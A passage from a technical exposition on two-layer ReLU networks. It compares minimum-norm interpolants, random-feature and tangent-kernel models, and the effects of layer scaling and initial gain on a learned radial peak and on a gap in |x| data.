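and the learned function is a combination of such kernels centred on the data points. The kernel centred at the origin contributes |x|³. Averaged over directions, the kernels centred at |x| ≥ 1 contribute only constants, r² and r⁴ inside the ball.

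### More inputs

With more inputs, the same argument gives the lower bound for the trained network, but the polynomial has a higher degree. For three inputs, s² + 1/8 is the best approximation of s on [0, 1] by an even polynomial of degree 2, and its largest error is 1/8. For d inputs, the even polynomial may have degree up to d − 1. If the smallest possible value of its largest error is e, the semi-norm of the solution is 2/e. Wojtowytsch proves that the solution has a cone at the origin for every odd d.

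| Inputs d | Best error e | Barron semi-norm | Slope at the tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 16 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 0.0676 | 29.6 | −1.99 |

For large d, the error is close to 0.28/(d − 1), a limit that Sergei Bernstein studied early in the twentieth century. The semi-norm therefore grows linearly, by about 7.1 for each additional input. Wojtowytsch states half this rate, about 3.6, because the proof multiplies the error by half the polynomial's degree, while Bernstein's limit uses the full degree. The exact values in the table fit the higher rate. Linear growth at either rate improves on the quadratic upper bound that follows from Ongie and colleagues' smooth bumps.

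The slope at the tip grows at most in proportion to √d. Wojtowytsch describes it in the abstract as growing like √d, but acknowledges in the conclusion that there is no matching lower bound.

Because of this linear growth, isolated points can be fitted with a fairly small semi-norm. To fit arbitrary labels, one can centre a peak on each data point and shrink it until it reaches zero at the nearest neighbour. A peak with radius R has 1/R times the semi-norm of a peak with radius 1. The total is at most the semi-norm of a peak with radius 1 times the sum of |y_j|/R_j over the data points, where y_j is the label and R_j the distance to the nearest neighbour. This is an upper bound on the smallest semi-norm that fits the labels, and it does not grow exponentially with d.

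In high dimensions, the peak is close to zero over most of the unit ball. Wojtowytsch proves that f(r) shrinks exponentially with d for any fixed r above 0.62, and the numerical solutions suggest the same for smaller r. With 31 inputs, Park and colleagues find that the solution is indistinguishable from zero beyond r = 0.4. Stretching it by a factor of 2.5 therefore hardly changes the fit and cuts the semi-norm to 40%. Training that trades a little accuracy for smaller weights favors the stretched peak, so experiments in high dimensions need to be compared with a rescaled solution.

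The random feature solution remains round as inputs are added. With five inputs, the same calculation gives

f(r) = (1 − r)⁴(1 + 4r + r²) = 1 − 9r² + 16r³ − 9r⁴ + r⁶

At r = 0.25 this is 0.65, while the trained network's solution is 0.50.

### A flat top

A small change to the data makes the trained network's problem much harder. Suppose f must equal 1 on a whole ball of radius ε around the origin, instead of only at the origin, and 0 for |x| ≥ 1 as before. The function g must then be level between −ε and ε, so it can bend only at s between ε and 1. With three inputs, the polynomial argument on this shorter interval gives a semi-norm of

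16(1 + ε)/(1 − ε)²

This is 21.7 for ε = 0.1 and 96 for ε = 0.5. The increase is moderate with three inputs, but it becomes exponential in d. Wojtowytsch proves that for large enough d the semi-norm is at least

ε²√d / (1 − ε²)^((d+1)/2)

With ε = 0.5 and 101 inputs, this lower bound is about 5.9 million, while the pointed peak costs about 710.

The difference comes from how closely an even polynomial can approximate s, because the semi-norm is large when the approximation is close. An even polynomial in s is an ordinary polynomial in t = s², so the problem is to approximate √t by polynomials. On an interval that starts at t = ε², the square root is smooth and the error falls exponentially as the degree d grows. On an interval that starts at t = 0, the square root has a vertical tangent and the error falls only in proportion to 1/d. The semi-norm therefore stays moderate for a pointed peak,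 which bends at the origin, but becomes large for a peak with a flat top.

It is not known whether the weight-decay penalty still grows exponentially in d if the data require only f ≥ 1 on the small ball instead of f = 1. A second hidden layer avoids the exponential growth. The first layer can compute an approximation of |x|, which has a small penalty because it is a cone, and the second can cut it off at the top and bottom with two neurons. Wojtowytsch estimates that the penalty of such a network grows only like d^(1/3).

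## When both layers move slightly

A lazily trained network follows its tangent model, which contains features from the inner weights as well as the random features from the outer weights. The tangent model is close to a random feature model only if the outer weights account for nearly all the change in the learned function. Both layers can move by a tiny fraction of their size and still contribute equally to that change. The layers' contributions depend on their relative sizes at the start, and the trained weights still reflect those sizes.

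### A quantity that training conserves

Let z_ij = w_i·x_j + b_i be the input to neuron i's ReLU at data point j, and let ρ_j be the error f(x_j) − y_j. With very small steps, and a suitable unit of time, gradient descent changes the neuron's weights at the rates

da_i/dt = −Σ ρ_j σ(z_ij)

dw_i/dt = −a_i Σ ρ_j σ′(z_ij) x_j

db_i/dt = −a_i Σ ρ_j σ′(z_ij)

Multiplying the first equation by a_i gives −a_i Σ ρ_j σ(z_ij). Taking the inner product of the second with w_i, multiplying the third by b_i and adding the two gives −a_i Σ ρ_j σ′(z_ij) z_ij. These results are equal, because σ′(z)z = σ(z) for a ReLU. So a_i² and |w_i|² + b_i² always grow or shrink at the same rate, which is why the quantity from the section on fully trained networks,

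δ_i = a_i² − |w_i|² − b_i²

keeps its starting value, whatever the data are. In the one-label example with α = 0.1, neuron 1 started at a = 1, w = 1, b = 0, so δ was 0. It ended at a = 2.71, w = 2.35, b = 1.35, and 7.34 − 5.52 − 1.82 is still 0.

Gradient descent with finite steps breaks the rule slightly. Each step changes δ_i by η² times the difference between the squared gradients of the two layers, so the drift is small when the steps are small.

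### Growing and turning

Put the inner weights and the bias into one vector v_i = (w_i, b_i). The neuron then computes q_i σ(u_i·(x, 1)), where q_i = a_i|v_i| is its coefficient and u_i = v_i/|v_i| is its direction. The coefficient sets how strongly the neuron bends f, and the direction sets where. Let G_i = Σ ρ_j σ′(z_ij)(x_j, 1) be the total pull of the errors on the neuron, and split it into a part along u_i and a part perpendicular to u_i. The equations above become

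dq_i/dt = −(a_i² + |v_i|²) G_along

q_i du_i/dt = −a_i² G_perp

Williams and colleagues use this split to tell two kinds of training apart. Here are three neurons that compute the same function, with q = 1, but have different values of δ:

| δ | a | Length of v | Speed of growth, a² + \|v\|² | Speed of turning, a/\|v\| |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.31 | 3.18 | 10.2 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
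| 10 | 3.18 | 0.31 | 10.2 | 10.1 |

With large inner weights (δ = −10), the coefficient changes about a hundred times faster than the direction, so the neuron acts as a random feature. With a large outer weight (δ = 10), the coefficient changes as fast as it does at δ = −10, but the direction changes a hundred times faster than it does there.

A third possibility is that both layers start large. A neuron with a = |v| = 10 has δ = 0 and turns at the same speed as the neuron in the middle row, but its effect on the output grows a hundred times faster, so the network fits the data before the neuron has turned noticeably. The network is therefore lazy, but the factors a² + |v|² = 200 and a² = 100 are of similar size, so the small turns matter about as much as the small changes in the coefficient, and this case needs the full tangent model.

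For a lazy network, the relevant number is therefore the ratio

R = E[a²]/E[|w|²]

because K_in is proportional to the outer weights squared and K_out to the inner weights squared. He initialization gives R = 1/m, so a wide network that starts this way is close to a random feature model even if one trains both layers. This agrees with Jin and Montúfar's theorem, in which training the inner weights makes a vanishing difference. Xavier initialization gives R close to 1/d in a wide network, and the gain does not affect R because it multiplies both layers. If a large gain makes a Xavier network lazy, its inner weights still contribute.

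### The two kernels near zero angle

Take inputs of length one, no biases, and Gaussian inner weights, and let t be the angle between two inputs. With each kernel scaled to equal 1 at t = 0, the closed formulas from the first section are

K_out: ((π − t) cos t + sin t)/π = 1 − t²/2 + t³/(3π) + …

K_in: (π − t) cos t/π = 1 − t/π − t²/2 + …

The angle t is never negative, so it behaves like a distance. A term in t has a corner at zero, as |x| does. A term in t² is smooth, and a term in t³ behaves like |x|³, whose first two derivatives are continuous but whose third is not. The random feature kernel's first non-smooth term is therefore cubic. If the two layers contribute equally, the tangent kernel is the sum 2 − t/π − t² + …, which has a corner. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* (Bietti and Mairal, 2019) gives the same two formulas.

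Biases extend this to the origin. If each b_i has the same distribution as a single inner weight, a neuron responds to the longer input (x, 1), and t becomes the angle between (x, 1) and (x′, 1). The origin is then the input (0, 1), a point like any other. For a point x at distance r from the origin,

K_out(x, 0) is proportional to π + r − arctan r = π + r³/3 − …

K_in(x, 0) is proportional to π − arctan r = π − r + …

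If the network starts at zero output, the tangent model's interpolant is a weighted sum Σ c_j K(x, x_j) of kernels centred on the data points. Only the kernel centred at x_j has a corner there, so the interpolant has a cusp at every data point with nonzero c_j, and the cusp's slope is proportional to c_j. If one data point is the origin, the peak there is pointed, even though the network is lazy.

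Uniform thresholds give the same result. With three inputs, inner weights of length one and thresholds uniform on [−T, T], averaging over directions gives

K_in(x, x′) = E[a²] (x·x′ + 1) (1/2 − |x − x′|/(8T))

for points within distance T of the origin. Where Bach's kernel for the random feature model has a term in |x − x′|³, this one has a term in |x − x′|.

At finite width, the tangent model jumps slightly at every threshold, so it has no true cusp. The cusp appears as the width grows and these jumps blend together.

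### A pointed peak without feature learning

The three-input peak, with f(0) = 1 and f(x) = 0 for |x| ≥ 1, shows how large the effect is. As before, the problem reduces to an even function g of one number, and the peak is f(r) = (1/r) ∫₀ʳ g(s) ds. Assume inner weights of length one, thresholds uniform on [−1, 1], infinite width, and a paired start, so that the initial output is zero. In the tangent model, outer weights, inner weights and biases all contribute to g:

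g(s) = 1 + ∫₀ˢ [h_a(c)(s − c) + h_w(c)s + h_b(c)] dc

Gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest total squared change in the weights, which is proportional to

∫₀¹ [h_a² + (h_w² + h_b²)/R] dc

The data require g to be zero beyond 1 and to integrate to zero. This amounts to three linear conditions on h_a, h_w and h_b, so the minimum comes from three linear equations. For R = 1 the solution is

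f(r) = 1 − 1.629r + 0.376r² + 0.136r³ + 0.117r⁴

| Model | Slope at the tip | f(0.1) | f(0.25) | f(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features (R = 0) | 0 | 0.948 | 0.738 | 0.313 |
| Tangent model, R = 0.01 | −0.56 | 0.914 | 0.709 | 0.330 |
| Tangent model, R = 0.1 | −1.32 | 0.864 | 0.651 | 0.322 |
| Tangent model, R = 1 | −1.63 | 0.841 | 0.619 | 0.304 |
| Trained network, smallest Barron semi-norm | −1.5 | 0.850 | 0.625 | 0.250 |

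The tangent model with R = 1 has a slightly steeper tip than the trained network's solution, but the two functions differ by at most 0.011 out to r = 0.25, which would be hard to see on a plot. The difference is clearer at r = 0.5, where the tangent model is 0.05 higher.

A rounded peak is therefore a sign of random features, not of lazy training in general. The rounding disappears quickly as R grows, because for small R the slope at the tip is about −96R. With 12,000 neurons, He initialization gives a slope of about −0.008, which looks flat. The Xavier ratio for three inputs, R = 1/3, gives a slope of −1.54.

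The corner comes from a change in what the norm penalises. In one dimension, Williams and colleagues write the tangent model's norm as the smallest total penalty over all ways of splitting f into parts. The penalty on the part from the outer weights is based on its squared second derivative, while the penalties on the parts from the inner weights and biases are based on first derivatives. A corner has infinite squared curvature but a finite squared slope, so the inner weights and biases can produce it with a finite penalty.

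### One derivative fewer

Bietti and Mairal measure the same difference through the feature map, the list of features that the kernel compares. Moving an input by a small angle t changes the random features by an amount proportional to t, but it changes the tangent features by an amount proportional to √t, which is much larger. As a result, functions of norm one can be arbitrarily steep in the tangent model, while the random feature model limits their slope. They also compared the two kinds of kernel for small convolutional networks on deformed images of digits. Small deformations moved the tangent features farther, relative to their size, than the features of the last layer alone.

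*A Neural Tangent Kernel Perspective of GANs* (2021) disputes the claim about steepness, partly because the tangent kernel had a bounded slope in its experiments when one input was fixed. That finding is compatible with the claim, because each kernel function K(x, x_j) and each finite sum of them has a bounded slope, even though no single bound holds for all functions of norm one. The paper also argues that the kernel is differentiable at its centre, which conflicts with the expansion above, where the slope tends to −1/π instead of zero.

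The random feature model requires exactly one more derivative than the tangent model. For even functions on the unit sphere in p dimensions, Bietti and Mairal show that bounded derivatives up to order p/2 guarantee a finite norm in the tangent model, while the random feature model needs order p/2 + 1. Appending a 1 to the input x gives p = d + 1, so the orders become (d + 1)/2 and (d + 3)/2, and the second matches Bach's result for random features. A cone lies in the Sobolev space of order s only if s is below d/2 + 1. This threshold falls between the two orders for every d, so a conical tip has a finite norm in the tangent model and an infinite one in the random feature model.

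The Laplace kernel, exp(−c|x − x′|), is a standard kernel with the same kind of corner. Geifman, Yadav and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Similarity between the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels* that, on the unit sphere, this kernel has the same function space as the tangent kernel of a two-layer ReLU network with biases. With either kernel, gradient descent needs about k^d steps to learn a pattern of frequency k. With the Gaussian kernel, which is smooth everywhere, the number of steps grows exponentially with k. The match holds only on the sphere, but Geifman and colleagues found that the two kernels performed almost identically on real data sets after suitable normalisation.

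Chen and Xu (2020), in *Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS*, extend the result to networks of any depth. Their expansion implies that, for small t, the tangent kernel of a network with k hidden layers, divided by its value at t = 0, is about 1 − kt/(2π). Depth makes the corner sharper without changing which functions have finite norm. Two kernels with the same function space can assign different norms to a function, so their interpolants of the same data can differ.

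### Same initial function, different split of scale

Rescaling a neuron leaves its function unchanged but alters δ, so two networks can start as the same function and train differently.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, varied the overall scale and its split between the layers separately. Each neuron had an outer weight ±ατ, an inner weight vector of length τ/α and no bias, so τ set the size of the initial function and α set the split. They then repeated Chizat and colleagues' teacher-and-student test. At large τ, training was lazy. At small τ, the neurons aligned with the teacher's directions when the outer weights were larger, but not when the inner weights were larger. In a sweep with 100 inputs, the test loss was lowest with a small τ and large outer weights.

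In that best case, the weights moved only a short distance, but the set of inputs that activated each neuron changed a great deal, because the inner weights are so small that a slight movement can completely change their direction. The total distance the weights move is therefore a poor measure of feature learning when the layers' weights differ in size. The large change in activation depends on the ReLU. In a linear network with a single output, changing a neuron's direction does not change which inputs it responds to, so large outer weights make training lazy.

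Kunin and colleagues also shrank the initial weights of the first layer in deeper networks. This sharpened the edge detectors in an image classifier, reduced the number of examples needed to learn a synthetic hierarchical task, and shortened the delay before a transformer generalised on modular arithmetic. Their theory does not cover deeper nonlinear networks, so these results support it only indirectly.

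Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, isolates the split further by fixing every neuron's initial function. "Gauge" is the freedom to rescale a neuron without changing what it computes. The target is a single ReLU neuron without bias, and the inputs are Gaussian. All m student neurons start with the same direction, at most 60 degrees from the target's, and the same coefficient 1/m.

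If every student has the same δ, they stay identical, turn to the target direction and share the feature equally. If one student has δ = D and the others have δ = −D, Wang proves that, for large enough D, the first student learns the whole feature, with its coefficient tending to 1 and the others' to zero. In the experiment with m = 8 and D = 32, the favoured student started with an outer weight of about 5.7 and an inner weight vector of length 0.022, and the other seven started with these sizes swapped.

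The favoured neuron turns quickly and removes most of the error before the others have turned much, so too little remains to make them catch up. For a single student, the time needed to align with the target is proportional to 1/D when δ = D and to D when δ = −D, so the ratio of the two times grows like D².

Wang then gave eight students different starting directions and a target with two features in ten dimensions. Moving the large outer weights from students 1 and 4 to students 2 and 3 changed which students learned the two features in all 20 random seeds. But the choice of split could not make up for poor starting directions. When both students with large outer weights started closer to the first feature, other students could keep part of the second.

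Both of Wang's single-feature networks end up computing the same function, because the training data in the theory cover the whole input space. The result is strong evidence that the split decides which neurons learn a feature, but it does not show how the split affects the function in a gap between data points. The evidence for that effect comes from the one-input theory and experiments of Williams and colleagues.

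Wang shows that when weight decay applies equally to both layers of a network without biases, the imbalance δ shrinks like exp(−2λt). This is how training reaches the balanced weights that a minimum of the penalised loss requires. A neuron that starts as a random feature can remain one only for a time of order 1/λ, unless its coefficient vanishes.

The initial split between the layers can also matter after a network has fitted its first task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies linear networks that multiply each input by a product of two weights and are trained on one task, then retrained on another. The split has no effect on the solution to the first task, but it affects the hidden weights that the second task starts from. When the earlier layer started smaller, the networks could reuse and adjust old features,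 which improved predictions on second tasks that needed only some of those features. The paper also reports that the same initialization choices affected generalisation in image classifiers and in transformers trained on modular arithmetic.

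## How initial gain changes the learned function

The gain γ multiplies the initial weights of both layers, so it does not change the ratio between them. It changes how large the starting weights are compared with the weights needed to fit the data, and how much of the random starting function can remain where there are no data. Park and colleagues tested the effect on two problems with known minimum-norm solutions: the |x| data with a gap and the peak at the origin.

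### What the gain sets before training

In a wide network with Xavier initialization, the squares of the outer weights add up to about 2γ². The squares of the m inner weights attached to each input also add up to about 2γ². The weight-decay cost therefore starts at

½(Σ a_i² + Σ |w_i|²) ≈ γ²(d + 1)

One can compare this number with the Barron semi-norm of the solution.

The second quantity is the variation of the starting function. Between the origin and a point at distance r, the starting output changes by a random amount whose standard deviation is at most

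γ²√(2/m) · r

This bound holds for any bias distribution that is symmetric around zero. The two formulas give the following values for the gains in the experiments:

| Problem | Gain | Cost at the start | Cost the solution needs | Variation of the starting function at r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 input, 200 neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.03 |
| 1 input, 200 neurons | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 input, 200 neurons | 5 | 50 | 2 | 2.5 |
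| 31 inputs, 12,000 neurons | 0.25 | 2 | about 60 | 0.001 |
| 31 inputs, 12,000 neurons | √2 | 64 | about 60 | 0.03 |
| 31 inputs, 12,000 neurons | 10 | 3,200 | about 60 | 1.3 |

At a small initial gain, the weights have to grow before the network can fit the data. At a large gain, they are already far larger than the solution needs, so small relative changes are enough.

### The gap in the |x| data

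Park and colleagues trained a 200-neuron network to fit |x| at 30 points, 15 equally spaced between −2 and −1 and 15 between 1 and 2. They used uniform Xavier initialization with gain 0.5, 1 or 5. They trained with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum (which carries over part of the previous steps), Adam, and L-BFGS (which estimates the curvature of the loss from past gradients). They ran each combination of gain and optimizer without weight decay and with weight decay of strength λ = 0.002 and 0.005.

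Any convex interpolant minimises the Barron semi-norm, so minimum-norm solutions in the gap can range from |x| to max(|x|, 1). Without weight decay and at small gain, all four optimisers came close to |x|. At gain 5, the error fell faster at first, but the fitted functions were often not convex, so they were not minimum-norm interpolants. The starting function at gain 5 varies by about 2.5 between the origin and the edge of the gap, more than the target does. Training at the 30 data points removes only part of that variation inside the gap.

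Weight decay made the gain-5 functions convex. Both weight decay and a larger gain pushed the solutions towards max(|x|, 1), the flattest choice. The fit worsened as the penalty rose, with a final loss of about 0.0002 at λ = 0.002 and 0.001 at λ = 0.005.

The semi-norm cannot explain the preference for the flat choice. One possible cause is that the penalty leaves out the biases. Weight decay shrinks w and does not touch b, so by itself it moves a threshold c = −b/w away from the origin at the rate

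dc/dt = λc

The errors at the data points can cancel this drift, so the drift is at most part of the explanation.

The choice of optimiser mattered much less than the gain and the penalty. L-BFGS seemed to depend least on the starting weights. With 1,000 neurons, repeated runs differed less and the functions were more convex and symmetric. The smaller differences agree with the formula above, which gives a variation of 1.1 at gain 5 for this width, instead of 2.5. At this width, plain gradient descent tended to produce functions made of a few straight pieces, while the other methods spread the bending more evenly.

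He initialization behaved like a large gain. The product of its outer and inner weight standard deviations equals that of Xavier initialization with gain γ = (m/d)^(1/4), which is 3.8 for 200 neurons and one input. A penalty of λ = 0.002 made the function convex at Xavier gain 5 but not under He initialization. Under He initialization, the function also deviated from a straight line between neighbouring data points next to the gap.

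### The peak in 3, 15 and 31 dimensions

The data for the peak come from a mixture of three parts: a point mass at the origin with label 1, a uniform distribution on the unit sphere with label 0, and a cloud, also with label 0, whose distance from the origin is uniform between 1 and 7. The results changed little when Park and colleagues varied the share at the origin between 0.1 and 0.4 and the share on the sphere between 0 and 0.4.

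The main runs used 12,000 neurons, normal Xavier initialization with gain √2 and no weight decay. Training used momentum and ran for 200,000 steps with batches of 50 examples. To compare the result with theory, Park and colleagues averaged the network's output over 500 random directions, plotted the average against distance, and rescaled the exact minimum-norm solution to match this curve.

| Optimiser | Stretch in 3 dimensions | Stretch in 15 dimensions |
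|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 1.05 | 2.55 |
| Stochastic gradient descent | 1.15 | 2.65 |
| Adam | 1.2 | 2.75 |

In 31 dimensions the stretch factor was 3.5, and a weight decay of 10⁻⁵ raised it to 3.8. Theory predicts some stretching in high dimensions, but Park and colleagues chose the factor by fitting the curve, so the high-dimensional runs test only the shape of the peak. The three-dimensional run is the stronger test because its stretch factor of 1.05 barely changes the prediction.

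The match was close in all three cases, but the averaged curves dipped slightly below zero before levelling off, which the exact solution never does. The dip was larger in higher dimensions and smaller for wider networks. The network's output also varied with direction, with a standard deviation of at most about 0.1 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.2 for Adam. This variation was mostly where the solution is nearly zero. Larger data sets reduced this variation and improved the fit.

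Normal and uniform Xavier initialization gave nearly the same results, although only the normal distribution is the same in every direction. A leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 for negative inputs also produced the same peak with the same stretch factors. No theorem predicts this, because the leaky ReLU's minimum-norm solution need not be the same function.

### Gains from 0.25 to 10

Park and colleagues varied the gain in 31 dimensions, where symmetric solutions are hardest to reach. They used uniform Xavier initialization and chose absolute error as the loss because the effects were weaker with squared error. They show one representative run for each setting.

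| Gain | Stretch of the peak |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9 |
| √2 | 3.8 |
| 10 | 4 |

A fortyfold change in gain changed the stretch by about 5%. At gain 10, weight decay of 10⁻⁴ improved the match to the theoretical curve and reduced the variation with direction, but it had less effect at the smaller gains. This may be because, by its formula, the starting function at gain 10 has a variation of about 1.3 at the edge of the ball, and much of that variation can remain after training in directions without data.

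The gain thus affected the peak much less than it affected the gap in the |x| data. Park and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from uniqueness. The |x| data have infinitely many minimum-norm interpolants, so the initialization can affect which one the network learns, but the peak has only one that is rotationally symmetric.

A pointed peak at high gain could also come from lazy training, so it is weak evidence that the neurons moved far. With Xavier's ratio between the layers, which the gain does not change, the tangent model's peak in three dimensions is already about as pointed as the minimum-norm solution's. A network that trains lazily at gain 10 would therefore have a pointed peak too. The tangent model and the minimum-norm solution might be easier to tell apart in 31 dimensions.

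The evidence that the weights move is stronger at the standard gain. By the estimate 1/(m·s) from the section on lazy training, shifting the output by 1 at gain γ requires a relative weight change of 1/(2γ²), which is 25% at gain √2 and 0.5% at gain 10.

### He initialization and the peak

In 31 dimensions, He initialization gives the same product of the layers' standard deviations as Xavier initialization with gain 4.4, but nearly all the size is in the inner weights. Park and colleagues found more variation with direction under He than under Xavier. Weight decay of 10⁻⁴ lowered the stretch from 4.9 to 4.2, so the peak fitted the data better.

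A second test in 31 dimensions used squared error and Adam, with more parameters than data points. The training loss fell below 0.001. Without weight decay, the learned function's average over directions was close to zero outside the unit ball, as it should be, but its values along single directions were far from zero, so the network predicted new points badly despite fitting its data. With weight decay, the function was much more symmetric but had a wider peak.

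The network did not become a random feature model in any of these runs, although wide-network theory predicts that limit for He scaling. The training methods may be the reason. The theory describes gradient descent on the squared error, whose gradient shrinks as the fit improves. With the absolute error, each example's gradient with respect to the network's output has the same magnitude however small the error is, and Adam rescales small gradients so that the weights keep moving.

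In the slides for a 2023 talk, Park and colleagues conclude from their experiments that networks with large initialization are less biased towards minimum-norm solutions. The one-dimensional runs strongly support this, and the radial runs support it mainly through the variation with direction.

### Deeper networks

Park and colleagues also trained networks with more than one hidden layer, each 250 neurons wide, on the radial data with gain √2. With weight decay, these networks closely resembled

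max(1 − |x|, 0)

which is the interpolant with the smallest maximum slope. A network with one hidden layer cannot have this function as its minimum-norm solution, because the kink along the unit sphere gives it an infinite semi-norm. Two hidden layers can build it cheaply by computing |x| first and then applying σ(1 − z).

Without weight decay, the deeper networks showed no strong tendency towards any shape. With it, the learned function was fairly stable across dimensions, starting scales and optimisers. The variation with direction also reversed, appearing inside the ball while the networks were almost perfectly symmetric outside it. Park and colleagues conjecture that max(1 − |x|, 0) is the minimum-norm interpolant here, but the theory of norms for deeper networks is not yet complete enough to state this precisely.

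### Frozen inner weights

Park and colleagues tested whether their networks were close to random feature models by freezing the inner weights and training only the outer ones on the same radial data, without weight decay. The resulting peak was flat at the origin instead of pointed, and in high dimensions it varied more with direction than the peak of the fully trained network.

They took the difference in shape as evidence that their ordinary runs were in the nonlinear regime. The difference rules out a pure random feature model but, for the reason given above, not lazy training in general. The estimated weight changes at gain √2 are stronger evidence that the ordinary runs were nonlinear.

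One detail looks odd. The frozen model at gain 5 gave a better peak than the one at gain √2, although a larger gain usually makes things worse. The figure's caption says that the run shown at gain 5 started its outer weights at zero, while the run at √2 drew them from the same distribution as the ordinary network. The two runs therefore differ in two ways, and the comparison does not isolate the gain. (The caption leaves some doubt about whether there was also a gain-5 run with random outer weights.)

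### Why one common factor changes nothing

Suppose one multiplies every frozen w_i and b_i by the same number k > 0. Each threshold −b_i/|w_i| stays where it is, and each feature is multiplied by k:

σ(kw_i·x + kb_i) = kσ(w_i·x + b_i)

The feature matrix Φ becomes kΦ and its pseudo-inverse becomes Φ⁺/k. The minimum-norm outer weights are now Φ⁺y/k, and the model's prediction at x, written with φ(x) for its list of features, is

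kφ(x) · Φ⁺y/k = φ(x) · Φ⁺y

The factor cancels exactly, at any width and for any data, so the gain can change the learned function of a frozen model trained to convergence in only two ways.

The first is the leftover initial function, the part of the random starting function that training leaves unchanged. The projection I − Φ⁺Φ does not depend on k, so the leftover is proportional to k times the size of the starting outer weights. If the gain multiplies both layers, the leftover grows like γ², so it is 12.5 times larger at gain 5 than at √2. With 12,000 neurons, the starting function varies by at most 0.03 at the edge of the ball at gain √2, and by at most 0.32 at gain 5. Starting the outer weights at zero would therefore clearly help at gain 5 but hardly matter at √2, where the random outer weights are probably not what spoiled the run.

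The second is a gain that multiplies the weights but not the biases, since this moves the thresholds. Park and colleagues do not say how they drew the biases, and there seems to be no public code to check. The biases cannot all have been zero in the frozen runs, because a rounded peak would then have been impossible.

Park and colleagues mention PyTorch's default settings for Adam, so they used that library. Its Xavier routine applies the gain to the one set of weights it receives. The default layer in PyTorch draws each bias uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, with no gain. If they kept this default, a threshold is typically spread over the range ±T with

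T ≈ (1/(γd)) √((m + d)/2)

| Inputs d | T at gain √2 | Neurons with thresholds inside the unit ball | T at gain 5 | Neurons with thresholds inside the unit ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 5% | 5.2 | 18% |
| 15 | 3.7 | 27% | 1.0 | 90% |
| 31 | 1.8 | 56% | 0.5 | 100% |

The ideal rounded peak in three dimensions is the same for all T ≥ 1. But a finite-width network has fewer neurons to build the peak when T is large, so the peak should vary more with direction. This could explain why the run at √2 looked worse.

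The same default would matter in the one-dimensional experiment, where the share of neurons that start with a threshold in the gap would be 4% at gain 0.5, 9% at gain 1 and 43% at gain 5. A gain sweep would therefore change both the scale of the network and the positions of its thresholds. Multiplying the biases by the gain as well would separate the two effects.

The initial gain can also change the learned function when training time is limited. The error along each eigenvector of ΦΦᵀ shrinks at a rate proportional to its eigenvalue, and multiplying the features by k multiplies every eigenvalue by k². A frozen model at gain 5 would therefore get as far in one step as a model at gain √2 gets in 12.5 steps of the same size. If the biases do not scale with the gain, the number of thresholds in the ball also grows in proportion to γ, which raises the factor for building the peak to about 44.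 Weight decay similarly prevents the gain from cancelling out, because a fixed λ has less effect when the features are larger.

### A model that can be solved at every gain

The smallest and largest gains correspond to different norms. A simpler model shows how one turns into the other. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied the diagonal linear network, a linear model whose coefficients are differences of squares:

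f(x) = Σ β_j x_j, with β_j = u_j² − v_j²

Training changes the u_j and v_j, which all start at the same value α. The starting function is zero, so no leftover function complicates the result. Gradient descent with very small steps multiplies u_j by an exponential factor and divides v_j by the same factor. At every moment, therefore,

β_j = 2α² sinh(θ_j)

where the list θ is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If training fits the data, this is exactly the condition for the interpolant with the smallest total penalty Σ Q(β_j), where

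Q(β) = β arcsinh(β/(2α²)) − √(β² + 4α⁴) + 2α²

For large α, Q is close to β²/(4α²), and the model finds the interpolant with the smallest sum of squares, as a linear model would. For small α, Q is close to |β|(ln(|β|/α²) − 1). The logarithm is large and nearly the same for all coefficients, so the model approaches the interpolant with the smallest sum of absolute values.

The penalty approaches a sum of absolute values slowly as α shrinks, because the logarithm still gives large coefficients a higher penalty per unit than small ones. At α = 0.01, a coefficient of 1 has a penalty of 8.2, while ten coefficients of 0.1 have a total penalty of 5.9. A sum of absolute values would be the same for both. If bends in a ReLU network follow a similar rule, a moderate gain should favour spreading a bend over many neurons when doing so leaves the Barron semi-norm unchanged. Larger gains moved the solutions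 in the |x| gap in this direction.

For infinitely wide two-layer ReLU networks, Neumayer, Chizat and Unser (2023), in *On the effect of initialization*, replaced gradient descent with the problem of fitting the data while moving the neurons as little as possible from their random start. They showed that this problem has a convex form, although training does not. As the starting scale goes from zero to infinity, the problem's solutions move continuously from the minimum-norm solution of a fully trained network to that of the kernel model. In their numerical tests, these solutions resembled the functions that gradient descent reached, including at intermediate scales.

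Least movement and gradient descent do not agree exactly, as the diagonal network shows. Take one training example, x = (2, 1) with label 1. The smallest sum of squares gives β = (0.4, 0.2), and the smallest sum of absolute values gives β = (0.5, 0). The second coefficient shows how far each rule has gone from one to the other:

| α | β₂ from gradient descent | β₂ from least movement |
|---|---|---|
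| 1 | 0.199 | 0.198 |
| 0.3 | 0.158 | 0.120 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.026 |
| 0.01 | 0.0070 | 0.0003 |

Gradient descent and the least-movement rule make the same transition, but gradient descent needs a smaller initial gain to complete it. The least-movement path is therefore a good guide to the order in which the solutions appear, but a less reliable guide to the gain at which each appears.

In some models, the initial scale changes how training proceeds but not where it ends. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, solved a two-layer linear network exactly, assuming that the output weights are always optimal for the current features. The data combine two binary concepts, such as shape and colour. They measure alignment as the cosine of the angle between the direction for "shape" among red objects and the direction for "shape" among blue ones.

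The final alignment depends only on the inputs and targets, but the largest alignment during training depends on the starting scale. In an example where the formulas give a final alignment of 0.33, the alignment peaks at 0.90 with a starting scale of 0.01, but at only 0.39 with a starting scale of 1. The starting scale therefore strongly affects the alignment when training stops early, although this effect disappears by the end of training.

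### The peak between round and pointed

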